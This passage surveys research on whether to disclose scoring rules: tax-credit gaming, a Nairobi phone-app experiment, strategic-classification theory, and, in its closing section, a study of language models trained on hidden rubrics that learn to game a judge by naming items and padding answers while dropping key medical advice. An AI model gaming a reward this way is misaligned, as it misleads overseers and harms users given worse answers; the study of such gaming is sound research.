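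The clustering is weak evidence of how much people worked, because random audits suggest that most of it came from false reports. To look for changes in real work, Chetty, Friedman and Saez studied employees, whose wages are much harder to misreport because employers also report them to the tax authority. They followed families around the birth of a first child, when parents become eligible for a much larger credit. In neighbourhoods where people knew more about the credit, wages moved further towards the range that earns the largest amount. Most of this change came from parents on very low wages, who earned more than similar parents elsewhere.

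Knowledge of the schedule helped some self-employed people claim money with false reports, but it also led some employees to work more, which is one of the credit's main purposes. Making the schedule harder to understand would probably have reduced both effects. The warehouse firm avoided this trade-off because its workers could understand the reward for speed without understanding how their speed would change later targets.

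In both studies, whether a rule was comprehensible depended on the agent as well as the rule. Most but not all workers found the warehouse rule opaque, and many people who would have missed its incentive to hold back could see a similar incentive in a simpler rule. The tax schedule was clear enough for people in some neighbourhoods to exploit, but people in others rarely did. An agent may also be able to exploit a rule without understanding it. Chetty, Friedman and Saez found more clustering in areas with more professional tax preparers, who can work out the most profitable income for a client who has never seen the schedule.

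## A field experiment in Kenya that revealed or hid the scoring rule

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with smartphone users in Nairobi that applied the same rule to similar people and chose at random who saw it. This is a cleaner test of disclosure than the earlier examples provide, because the warehouse firm refused to test a more transparent version of its pay rule, and Americans who knew the tax schedule may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The researchers also tested a method for designing rules that stay reasonably accurate when people know them.

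### An app that paid people for seeming rich

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that assess applicants by how they use their phones. By one 2018 estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Lenders keep their formulas secret, but a determined fraudster can work them out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about one who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

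Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. With the Busara Center, a research centre in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of each person's calls, texts, app use, movements and other behaviour. Every Wednesday it offered participants a new "challenge", and a week later they received their earnings by mobile money.

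In the last eight weeks of the study, the challenges rewarded people for using their phones like a certain kind of person. One offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner". Others rewarded people whose phone use suggested that they were intelligent, married or good with technology. The app made its guesses with simple formulas. In shillings, the ordinary formula for income was

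payment = 301 − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received + 0.625 × calls made.

The researchers derived the scoring rule from weeks without incentives, when people with higher incomes tended to make more calls, send fewer texts and receive more. Under the rule, someone who made 60 calls, sent 40 texts and received 50 in a week would earn about 326 shillings.

The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula. Participants in the hidden condition learned only which characteristic the app was meant to detect and how much they could earn. Those in the disclosed condition also saw the formula in plain words, with rounded numbers, and could move sliders to see how more calls or fewer texts would change their pay. Once participants had seen the formula for a characteristic, they never received a hidden challenge for it.

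Making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income, so whatever participants did to increase their score was gaming. The experiment therefore measures the harm from disclosure but not the benefit it can have when people respond by really improving.

### Measuring how hard each behaviour is to fake

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard each behaviour was to change and took this into account when they chose the weights. They did not use only the behaviours that seemed hard to fake, because people can fake most behaviours with some effort, and one that is easy to fake may still contain useful information.

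The app first recorded how participants used their phones when they had no incentive to change their behaviour. In other weeks it paid them for a single behaviour, at a rate the researchers drew at random. One challenge, for example, paid 12 shillings for every incoming call. A few rates were negative, so participants lost money each time they did the specified behaviour. Because the rates were random, the researchers could conclude that the money caused any systematic differences in behaviour between people on high and low rates.

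The method assumes that each further change in behaviour is harder than the last. Moving a behaviour *n* units away from its natural level costs a person ½*cn*², where *c* depends on the behaviour and the person. If a rule pays β per unit, the person gains β*n* − ½*cn*², which is largest when

*n* = β / *c*.

The researchers could therefore work out *c* from how strongly people responded to each rate. With payments in US cents, they estimated *c* at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. Paying a typical person 1 cent per text would lead them to send about 29 more texts, while 1 cent per call would lead to only about 2 more calls. Receiving calls was harder still, at 1.11, and people hardly changed the average length of their evening calls. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as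 someone at the 10th.

The last step is to choose the weights. With two behaviours, an ordinary method picks the constant α and the weights β₁ and β₂ that minimise the average of

(*y* − α − β₁*x*₁ − β₂*x*₂)²,

where *y* is the payment a person ought to get and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the person's natural behaviours. The robust method minimises the average of

[*y* − α − β₁(*x*₁ + β₁/*c*₁) − β₂(*x*₂ + β₂/*c*₂)]².

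The second formula replaces each natural behaviour with the behaviour the researchers expect once people know the weights. The robust method therefore has to account for how a larger weight on a behaviour also encourages people to fake it.

### Two behaviours that predict equally well

Suppose the right payment is 1 shilling for each text a person naturally sends and each call they naturally make. The numbers of texts and calls each have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated, so they are equally useful for predicting the right payment. Half the people can't game the rule. For the other half, *c* is 0.05 for texts and 0.5 for calls, which makes calls ten times as hard to fake.

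An ordinary rule gives texts and calls a weight of 1 each and is perfectly accurate as long as people behave naturally. If the principal publishes it, each gamer sends 1/0.05 = 20 extra texts and makes 1/0.5 = 2 extra calls, which earns 22 shillings. The principal can take 11 shillings off everyone's payment to keep the average right, but it then overpays every gamer by 11 and underpays everyone else by 11.

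The robust method lowers the weight on texts to 0.56 and the weight on calls to 0.93. Gamers now send about 11 extra texts and make just under 2 extra calls, which earns them about 8 shillings. After the principal takes 4 off everyone's payment, gaming causes an error of 4 in each direction instead of 11. The lower weights also introduce other errors, because someone who naturally sends 10 more texts than average receives only 5.6 shillings for them. The table compares the total error with that of a rule that ignores texts. Total error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more than small ones.

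| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Error when published (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 11.0 |
| Ignores texts | 0 | 0.98 | 10.0 |
| Robust | 0.56 | 0.93 | 6.0 |

Ignoring texts prevents most of the gaming but discards half the information. If people didn't game the scoring, the robust rule would still have an error of 6, while the ordinary rule would have none.

Gaming causes errors because some people are better at it than others. If everyone were equally good at it, they would all earn an extra 22 shillings under the ordinary rule. The principal could then subtract 22 shillings from every payment, and the rule would be as accurate as before, although everyone would have wasted effort on texts and calls. Gaming can even make a rule more accurate if the people who deserve higher payments are also better at it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate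 a case like this in their online appendix, and the average squared error of an ordinary rule falls from 24.6 to 20.5 once people respond to it.

Companies more often deal with gaming by keeping a rule secret and rebuilding it from recent data when it stops working. This can fail because people respond to the new rule too. In another simulation, designed so that gaming would do a lot of damage, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it and about 4,200 once people responded. Rebuilding the rule from their new behaviour reduced the error to about 1,500, but a second rebuild brought it back to about 4,200, because the method kept switching between the same two kinds of rule. Rebuilding from all the past data instead of only the latest round worked much better, and eventually reached an error of 7.2, compared with 6.9 for the robust rule.

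### People who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong

Compared with weeks without incentives, participants who saw the ordinary formula for income made an average of 13.7 more calls a week and sent 17.5 fewer texts, both of which would raise their pay. Those who saw only the challenge made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, both of which would lower it. But behaviour varied so much from week to week that any of these four changes could be due to chance.

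Across all the characteristics, 75 per cent of the estimated changes were in the direction the formula rewarded when participants could see the formula, compared with 39 per cent when they couldn't. When it was hidden, 14 per cent of the changes were statistically significant in the rewarded direction and 21 per cent were significant in the opposite direction.

This suggests that some participants in the hidden condition tried to game the app but guessed the rule wrong. For example, they may have expected a rich person to send a lot of texts. Opacity seems to have worked at least partly by misleading people who kept trying but gained little from the effort, and not only by making people give up. A hidden rule whose weights matched common sense would offer less protection against gaming.

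### The measured cost of disclosure

For each characteristic, the researchers tested an ordinary formula and a robust one. The robust formula for income shrank the weight on texts sent from −0.395 to −0.107 and replaced texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which were somewhat harder to fake. It reduced the weight on calls only from 0.625 to 0.542.

The next table gives the average error across all the characteristics. The error is how far payments were from what participants should have received given their actual characteristics. The hidden figures come from 1,344 weekly observations of participants. People in the hidden condition couldn't tell which kind of rule applied to them, so the researchers used all of these observations to evaluate both kinds. The disclosed figures come from 2,544 weekly observations, split about equally between the two kinds of rule.

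| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The researchers' main estimate for the robust rule is an increase of 9.3 per cent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. They calculate this by comparing the robust rule's error when disclosed with the ordinary rule's error when hidden, which is the right comparison for a lender that now uses a secret ordinary rule and is considering publishing a robust one. The 11 per cent in the table is the increase in the robust rule's error when it is disclosed rather than hidden.

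Robust rules were 11 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones when participants could see the formula. If the rules were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. For income alone, with between 74 and 90 observations in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. Robust rules also did slightly better when the formula was hidden, but that could be chance too. In weeks without incentives, when participants behaved naturally, the robust rules would have been only slightly less accurate, with an average error of $3.74 compared with $3.66 for the ordinary ones.

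People gamed the ordinary rules much less than the researchers' model predicted. When those rules were disclosed, the model predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was close, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to fake.

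Cheaper methods might therefore do almost as well. In simulations for income, the robust rule had a predicted error of $3.59 when disclosed, and the ordinary rule $3.88. A rule limited to the half of the behaviours that were hardest to fake had a predicted error of $3.60. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. A robust rule based on these guesses had a predicted error of $3.64, even though the guesses were only loosely related to the measured costs. For intelligence, all four rules had predicted errors within 2 cents of each other.

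### How reliable is the 23 per cent?

An earlier version of the study, the 2023 revision of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), estimated that disclosure reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 17 per cent and of the robust ones by 6 per cent, compared with the same rules when hidden. The researchers have since revised their analysis, and the estimates are now 23 and 11 per cent.

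A more serious doubt comes from a check in the appendix, in which the researchers repeated the comparison without participants who had earlier taken challenges that paid them for one of the behaviours in the formula they now faced. This removed only about one in seven observations from the hidden condition, but the ordinary rules' hidden error rose from $3.78 to $5.12. Their disclosed error was $4.68, so disclosure appears to have made them more accurate in this sample. The robust rules also had a lower error when disclosed ($4.11) than when hidden ($4.41). The hidden error for the ordinary rules has a standard error of $0.45, so the reversal could be chance. It may also come from the way the researchers averaged the errors, since a formula with only a few participants left can count as much as any other. The robust rules still did better than the ordinary ones in this sample, so the evidence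 for the robust method is firmer than the evidence for how much accuracy is lost through disclosure.

The choice of characteristics probably made gaming look more damaging than it usually is. Björkegren and colleagues had announced in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments, that they would vary how transparent the rule was. They later decided to favour characteristics for which the ordinary and robust rules differed sufficiently. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones.

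The ordinary rules were also poor predictors before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences between participants in income or intelligence. For intelligence, the ordinary rule's predicted error without gaming was $4.97, compared with about $5.00 if everyone had simply been paid $5. Most of the error in every condition therefore had nothing to do with disclosure. The same amount of gaming would raise the error of a much more accurate rule by a larger percentage.

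Participants had little to gain from gaming. The average payment in the disclosed condition was between $3.50 and $4, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but they would have received most of it without changing their behaviour. The extra calls and reduced texting of those who saw the ordinary formula for income were worth only about 15 cents a week. With a larger reward, people would presumably try harder to game a rule they could see and to work out one that was hidden.

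The formulas were also unusually easy to understand. None used more than three behaviours, and participants had a calculator. A lender's formula might combine hundreds of behaviours in ways that few borrowers could follow, so publishing it might cause less gaming, as with the warehouse rule.

The experiment also gave people little chance to discover a hidden formula. Each challenge lasted about a week, and the characteristics changed over the eight weeks. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly, compare results and share what they learn, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed only months. The low errors in the hidden condition therefore apply mainly to new rules. In this experiment, the robust rules were about as accurate as the ordinary ones when hidden and more accurate when revealed, so a lender that expects its formula to leak has a reason to use a robust rule even if it never publishes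 it.

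## A hidden acceptance rule in learning theory

The Kenyan app paid people slightly more or less depending on how they used their phones. Lenders, colleges and employers more often make yes-or-no decisions, where an applicant who just misses the standard gets nothing. Learning theorists have modelled what happens when these organisations anticipate gaming and keep their rules secret, and in many of the models the secrecy makes decisions worse.

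### Raising the bar to allow for gaming

The problem they study is called *strategic classification*, which Podimata credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with introducing in 2016. A designer wants to accept qualified people and reject everyone else, and chooses a rule for deciding based on their data. People see the rule and can spend money or effort to alter their data before the designer applies it. In the basic version, altering the data never makes anybody more qualified. A person whom the rule would reject finds the change that would get them accepted for the least money or effort. They make that change if acceptance is worth more to them than what they would spend, and otherwise change nothing.

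Suppose people are qualified if their true score is at least 10, and anyone will inflate their score by up to 2 points to be accepted. True scores are spread evenly between 5 and 15. If the designer publishes a bar of 10, everyone with a true score of 8 or more gets in, including the fifth of the population who score between 8 and 10 and are unqualified. If the designer publishes a bar of 12, people need a true score of at least 10 to reach it, so all the qualified people pass and nobody else does. However, those with true scores between 10 and 12 have to spend effort on looking better than they are.

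### The price of opacity

Now suppose the designer keeps the bar of 12 secret and everyone believes it is 11. People with scores between 10 and 11 raise them to 11 and stop. People with scores between 11 and 12 think they have already passed and do nothing. The designer rejects both groups, a fifth of the population, although all of them are qualified.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the *price of opacity*. If *f* is the designer's rule and *b* is the rule people believe in, the price is

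err(*f*, *b*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where err(*f*, *b*) is the share of people *f* misjudges after they have altered their data to satisfy *b*. A positive price means that the designer would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. In the example it is 0.20 − 0 = 0.20.

Better guesses about the bar don't necessarily lower the price. The table shows what happens in the example as the believed bar changes. The second column measures how wrong the belief is by the share of people whose true scores lie between the believed bar and the real one.

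| Bar people believe in | Share of people between the two bars | Qualified people rejected, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 20% |
| 11.9 | 1% | 20% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 12.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 13 | 10% | 10% |

Guessing the acceptance bar slightly too low is as bad as guessing it much too low, because people stop as soon as they think they have done enough. Guessing slightly too high does little harm, since it discourages only the few who could have reached the real bar but not the one they guessed.

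Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result depends on whether the rule is public the *enlargement set*. They prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever this set's share of the population is more than twice the error of the published rule. (They write that error as the lowest error any published rule could achieve, plus whatever the designer's own rule adds to it.)

For the proof, let *A* be the share of people whom the designer judges correctly if the rule is public and wrongly if it is hidden, and let *B* be the share for whom the reverse is true. The price of opacity is *A* − *B*, and the size of the enlargement set is *A* + *B*, so the price equals the size of the enlargement set minus 2*B*. The published rule misjudges everyone counted in *B*, so *B* can't be larger than that rule's error. If the enlargement set is more than twice that error, the price must therefore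 be positive. In the example, the published rule makes no errors, so an enlargement set of any size above zero makes the price positive. The price can also be positive when this condition isn't met.

### Why secrecy conflicts with a raised bar

A bar of 12 gives the right results only if qualified people with scores below 12 raise them, and secrecy prevents some of them from doing so. A designer who expects secrecy to stop all gaming should leave the bar at 10, which would work perfectly if nobody altered their data. Raising the bar and hiding it each make sense alone, but a hidden bar of 12 wrongly rejects a fifth of the population if nobody responds to it. Ghalme and colleagues call a firm that does both "optimistic", because it hopes that a rule designed for informed people will also work on people who are guessing.

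In their model, hiding a rule can only add rejections, because people who know the rule always satisfy it when that is worth the effort. Secrecy therefore reduces the designer's error when most of the additional people rejected are unqualified, as can happen if the designer has not allowed for gaming. With a published bar of 10, the designer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the population. If the designer hides that bar and everyone believes it is 11, people with true scores between 8 and 9 give up, and the error falls to 10 per cent, which makes the price of opacity −0.10. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in a simulation that drew people from two overlapping groups, and the price stayed negative however much people learned about the rule.

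Secrecy also works if the designer knows how people will misread the rule. If they always guess one point too low, the designer can set a secret bar of 10. Everyone thinks the bar is 9, so nobody raises their score past 9, and all the qualified people pass and nobody else does. Ghalme and colleagues prove more generally that a designer who knows how people's beliefs depend on the rule can learn a nearly optimal rule from enough data. They consider this knowledge unrealistic because a designer who hides the rule usually can't see what people believe about it.

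The people in the model also trust their own guesses unusually firmly. Somebody who thought the bar was about 11.9 would probably aim a little higher to be safe. If everyone who altered their score in the example raised it by up to 0.2 more than seemed necessary, without exceeding their limit of 2, everyone with a true score between 10 and 11.9 would reach 12. The error would fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, because only people between 11.9 and 12 would still fail, thinking they didn't need to change anything. But the same margin would not help people who thought the bar was 11.

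### Simulated loan applicants

Ghalme and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations where people learn a secret rule from other people's results. In one, true scores followed a bell curve and half the population was qualified. Each person estimated the bar from between 4 and 4,096 examples, each showing another person's score and whether the designer had accepted that person. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with very few examples, fell to about 0.3 by 100 examples, and then stopped falling, although people's estimates were already very accurate by about 30 examples.

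This fits the table, in which people who underestimate the bar by 0.1 fare as badly as those who underestimate it by 1. In a related simulation, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and zero in the others, as expected if people guessed slightly too low about half the time. The price stayed large when people could alter more characteristics.

The paper also used records of 20,222 loans from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending website, to predict whether Prosper had given each loan a credit grade of B or better. The predictions used six characteristics, such as the borrower's available credit and length of credit history. An ordinary rule was right 84 per cent of the time when nobody altered their data. A rule designed to allow for gaming did about as well when simulated applicants knew the rule and altered their data in response. When they had to infer the rule from a few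 examples, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, no better than if they hadn't responded at all. With 4,096 examples, it was still about 4 points lower. With 1,024 examples, most applicants who changed their data moved in the right direction, but many didn't change it enough to meet the standard.

Giving applicants a safety margin reduced the loss, but nearly eliminating it took about 1,000 examples and a margin equal to a tenth of the most they were willing to spend. Few real borrowers could collect 1,000 examples, although an organised group might. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that asked the public for data to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

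The borrowers' responses in these results are simulated and follow the model exactly. The records are real, but nobody in them was responding to the researchers' rule, and the credit grade is Prosper's own prediction of risk. The study therefore doesn't show how opacity would affect decisions about who repays. In the Kenyan field test, where real people responded, the rules designed to account for gaming were more accurate when hidden. One possible reason for the difference is that participants there didn't have to reach a threshold, so nobody lost the whole reward by stopping just short of one.

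### Revealing part of the rule

A designer can also disclose only part of a rule. A company might tell applicants which topics an interview will cover, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of partial disclosure. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each possible rule is. The designer announces a set of rules that must include the real one. People discard the rules outside the set, keep the relative odds of those that remain, and choose the change that maximizes their chance of acceptance minus its cost.

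In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people who score at least 1.9 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by any amount costs that amount. The best bar the designer can publish is 2, the top of the scale. Everyone with a true score above 1 raises it to 2 and passes, so the designer wrongly accepts everyone between 1 and 1.9 and judges only 55 per cent of people correctly.

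Now suppose the bar is 2, but the designer says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and people think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 1.8. Someone with a score of 1.5 can raise it to 1.8 at a cost of 0.3 and expects a 90 per cent chance of passing. Going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 but raise that chance by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1, so this person stops at 1.8 and fails. Someone who starts at 1.95 goes on to 2, because doing so costs only 0.05. Going on to 2 is worthwhile only for people who start above 1.9, so the designer accepts exactly the qualified and is right 100 per cent of the time.

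People learn nothing from this announcement, because they already believed the bar was either 1.8 or 2. The example shows that silence can work better than full disclosure, but it depends on people being 90 per cent sure of the wrong bar. If applicants returned the next year, they would know that people with 1.8 had failed. The designer also needs secrecy only because the scale stops at 2. On a longer scale, the designer could publish a bar of 2.9, which only people with a true score of at least 1.9 would find worth reaching.

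Saying something can also beat both silence and full disclosure. Go back to the example where people are qualified at 10 and acceptance is worth 2 points of effort, but suppose the designer is stuck with a bar of 11, perhaps because a law sets it. People think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 15. The designer has three options:

- It can publish the bar. Everyone with a true score of at least 9 then gets in, including the unqualified people between 9 and 10.
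- It can say nothing. Each point of effort then raises the chance of passing by only a sixth, which is worth a third of a point, so nobody makes an effort. Qualified people between 10 and 11 fail.
- It can announce that the bar is somewhere between 11 and 12. Reaching 12 now guarantees acceptance, and only people with true scores of at least 10 find that worth the effort, so exactly the qualified pass.

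The figures are invented, but they follow a result that Cohen and colleagues prove for people who consider every bar within a range equally likely. If the announced range is narrow enough, people who make an effort aim for the top of it, so the designer can control who makes the effort by choosing the top of the range, even when the real bar can't move. If the range is too wide, nobody responds. When people hold more complicated beliefs, finding the best announcement can be computationally intractable.

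Cohen and colleagues also show that whether to publish the rule depends on which mistakes the designer most wants to avoid. In their setting with a single score, a designer who says nothing never accepts more unqualified people than one who publishes the rule, whatever beliefs people start with. But publishing the rule always minimizes wrongful rejections. A body that licenses surgeons might therefore have a reason to keep its rule secret that an agency paying disability benefits does not.

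### When people want a guarantee

People in that model are willing to gamble, whereas those in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assume the worst and alter their data only if the change would satisfy every rule the designer says it might use. In one example, a firm announces that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which.

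Suppose candidates will put up to 2 units of effort into preparation, and the firm has privately decided to test problem-solving. One candidate is 1.5 units short of the standard in both problem-solving and algorithms. If she knew the topic, she would put in 1.5 units and pass, but preparing for both would take 3, so she doesn't prepare, and she fails. Another candidate is 1.5 units short in problem-solving but already good at algorithms. He puts in 1.5 units and passes. The firm has favoured the candidate who knows algorithms without testing algorithms. It can't do this with candidates who are already good at problem-solving, because they pass without preparing, however little they know about algorithms.

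Ambiguity can therefore make a simple rule behave like a more complicated one. Hikri and Rosenfeld generated artificial data in which no simple weighted score with a cutoff could separate the qualified from the rest. Once people responded, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent for a published rule that allowed for gaming. Accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent when the designer could name two possible rules, and to 99.2 per cent with three. Hiding only the cutoff does not have this benefit, because people still know what to improve. In experiments that combined real data with simulated responses, accuracy was usually highest with a moderate amount of ambiguity rather than the maximum.

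As with Ederer and colleagues' random pay weights, the benefit depends on the agent's attitude to risk. A candidate willing to gamble who heard that the firm would probably test problem-solving might prepare for that topic alone. If she put the chance at 80 per cent and valued the job at 2, she would expect to gain 1.6 for an effort of 1.5, and she would pass if the firm did test problem-solving.

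### Rules that change as the designer learns

So far the designer has known enough to choose a good rule at the start. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who has to learn a good rule by judging people one at a time and finding out after each decision whether it was right. People can't see the current rule, but they know all the earlier ones, as applicants might know a university's past cutoff scores. They respond to a weighted average of those earlier rules. The most recent has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, for some γ between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, people respond almost entirely to the most recent of these rules, and older rules count for more as γ rises.

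Suppose a college accepts either a portfolio or a test score from each applicant. Qualified applicants can submit either, but unqualified ones can submit only a portfolio. The college has accepted portfolios for years without a mistake, because everyone who applied was qualified. Then it discovers that it has admitted an unqualified applicant, and starts accepting only test scores. If it announces the change, qualified applicants submit test scores and the college makes no further mistakes.

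If the college keeps the change secret, qualified applicants go on submitting portfolios and it rejects them. With γ = 0.9, the new rule has to be in force for seven rounds before it outweighs all the old ones. If every applicant in those rounds is qualified, the college makes seven more mistakes. With γ = 0.99, it makes 69. This is a simplified version of the example that Shao and colleagues use to show that hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by an amount proportional to

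1/(1 − γ).

This factor is 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99. It applies to the *mistake bound*, the largest number of mistakes the designer can be forced to make when people arrive in the worst possible order, so a real college with γ = 0.9 wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. A designer with only a few candidate rules can limit its mistakes by accepting anyone whom at least one remaining candidate would accept, and discarding candidates as they prove wrong. The number of mistakes then depends on the number of candidates, not on how long people's memories are.

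Secrecy can also make the designer's data less informative. People who know a published rule and can't satisfy it have no reason to alter their data, so the designer sees their true data when it rejects them. People who are guessing may alter their data and still fail. The designer then can't tell what their true data was, so it learns less from wrongly rejecting them. Shao and colleagues show that this can multiply the mistake bound by up to roughly the number of kinds of people who could present the same data. Their best guarantee for a designer with a hidden rule includes both factors, but they prove only that each is unavoidable in some circumstances, not that both apply in full at once.

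These results assume that one of the candidate rules would judge everyone correctly if people knew it, and that the designer doesn't randomize. The penalty for long memories also comes from changing the rule. If the designer found the right rule and kept it, the average of past rules would come to match it, and the rule would no longer be hidden. Frequent secret changes are therefore the worst policy for a designer who wants qualified people to respond. They suit someone who wants to stop people from learning a trick, such as an inspector who varies the days of visits.

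### Who gets to know the rule

A secret rule also affects people differently depending on whom they know. If the designer in the first example hides a bar of 12, a qualified applicant with a score of 10.5 whose friends have worked out the bar will raise the score to 12 and pass. An equally qualified applicant whose friends think the bar is 11 will raise the score only to 11 and fail.

Ghalme and colleagues found this pattern in the Prosper data. When simulated applicants had seen only a few other people's results, the secret rule rejected about half of the creditworthy ones who would have passed had they known it. The share was lower for those who had seen more. Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also simulate what individual borrowers would have learned from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have qualified without changing anything, but the rule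 had rejected nearly everyone she knew. She drew the wrong conclusion from their results, altered her data and was rejected as a result. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort, but knew too few people to learn this and didn't try.

The gap can also affect how much people really improve. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies groups whose members learn about a hidden rule from one another and can change how qualified they are through effort. Even when the designer chooses the rule that produces the most improvement across all groups, some groups may end up less qualified than they began, because they put their effort into the wrong things. The overlap in the groups' information limits how much their improvement can differ.

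*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares groups that receive equally unreliable signals about a scoring rule but differ in how easily they can change their data. If people take the signals at face value, the gap between the groups can grow without limit as the signals get worse, and the advantaged group, which finds change easier, can lose more.

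The cost formula from the Kenyan study shows how this could happen. Suppose a false signal suggests that each unit of some behaviour earns 1, when it earns nothing. Someone for whom *n* units cost ½*cn*² will produce 1/*c* units and waste 1/(2*c*) on them. A person with *c* = 0.5 wastes 1, while a person with *c* = 0.05, who finds the behaviour ten times easier, wastes 10. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap stays bounded if people weigh each signal against what they already believed, since they will act less on a signal they know is unreliable.

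## Language models trained on a score they never see

Applicants have to guess a hidden rule before they can respond to it, and they often guess wrong. A language model in reinforcement learning can learn to exploit a hidden rule without guessing it, much as the boat-racing program found its circle of targets.

### How a rubric trains a model that hasn't read it

A computer program can check the answers to many mathematical problems. For questions without a single right answer, such as requests for medical advice, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, for each question. A second language model, the *judge*, decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the score for an answer is

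(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

This is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, as a share of the total weight.

Suppose a parent asks a model about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four equally weighted criteria: the answer should judge correctly how urgent the case is, mention fluids, name a suitable medicine and use headings. The model writes four answers, and a judge scores them against the rubric, which the model doesn't need to see. One answer meets three criteria and scores 0.75, two meet two criteria and score 0.5 each, and one meets a single criterion and scores 0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The best answer gets 1.41, the middle two get 0 and the worst gets −1.41. GRPO then adjusts the model's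 parameters to make the wording of the best answer more likely and that of the worst less likely.

### Why cheap criteria come first

A correct judgement of urgency and a reminder about fluids each add 0.25 to the score, although the judgement takes medical reasoning and the reminder takes almost none. A model that misses the difficult criterion can make up the loss with an easy one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of this kind of training, argues that a system that maximises the expected score therefore has no reason to prefer the difficult criterion. This argument concerns what the score rewards and doesn't prove what a model will learn in training.

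The way training samples answers gives easy criteria a further advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a model mentions fluids in 30 per cent of its answers but judges the urgency correctly in only 2 per cent. If it writes a group of eight answers to each question, about 94 per cent of the groups will contain some answers that mention fluids and some that don't, so training can compare them. Only about 15 per cent will contain an answer that judges the urgency correctly. In the rest, the urgency criterion has no effect on the comparison. A model can therefore learn the easy criteria well before the hard ones, even if it is never told which are which.

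*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what the score rewarded before any training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and having the judge score them again. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the score by about 1 point out of 100. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer that lost its main recommendation could therefore still score higher if it also gained a medical term.

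They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics. Its score on criteria like those it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that doctors had written, and that the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one that the answer shouldn't bury a referral in text.

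Cutting the answers by 42 per cent hardly changed the result, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the criteria helped more. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only if an answer met all the criteria in a group, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Like paying a salesperson for the lower of two scores, this change doesn't depend on hiding anything. A fuller version, which also withheld credit for specified failures, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

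The damage varied by field. When two language models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in creative and other writing. In science they disagreed almost completely. The doctors wrote the medical criteria, but another language model applied them, so the medical result also depends on that model's judgement.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

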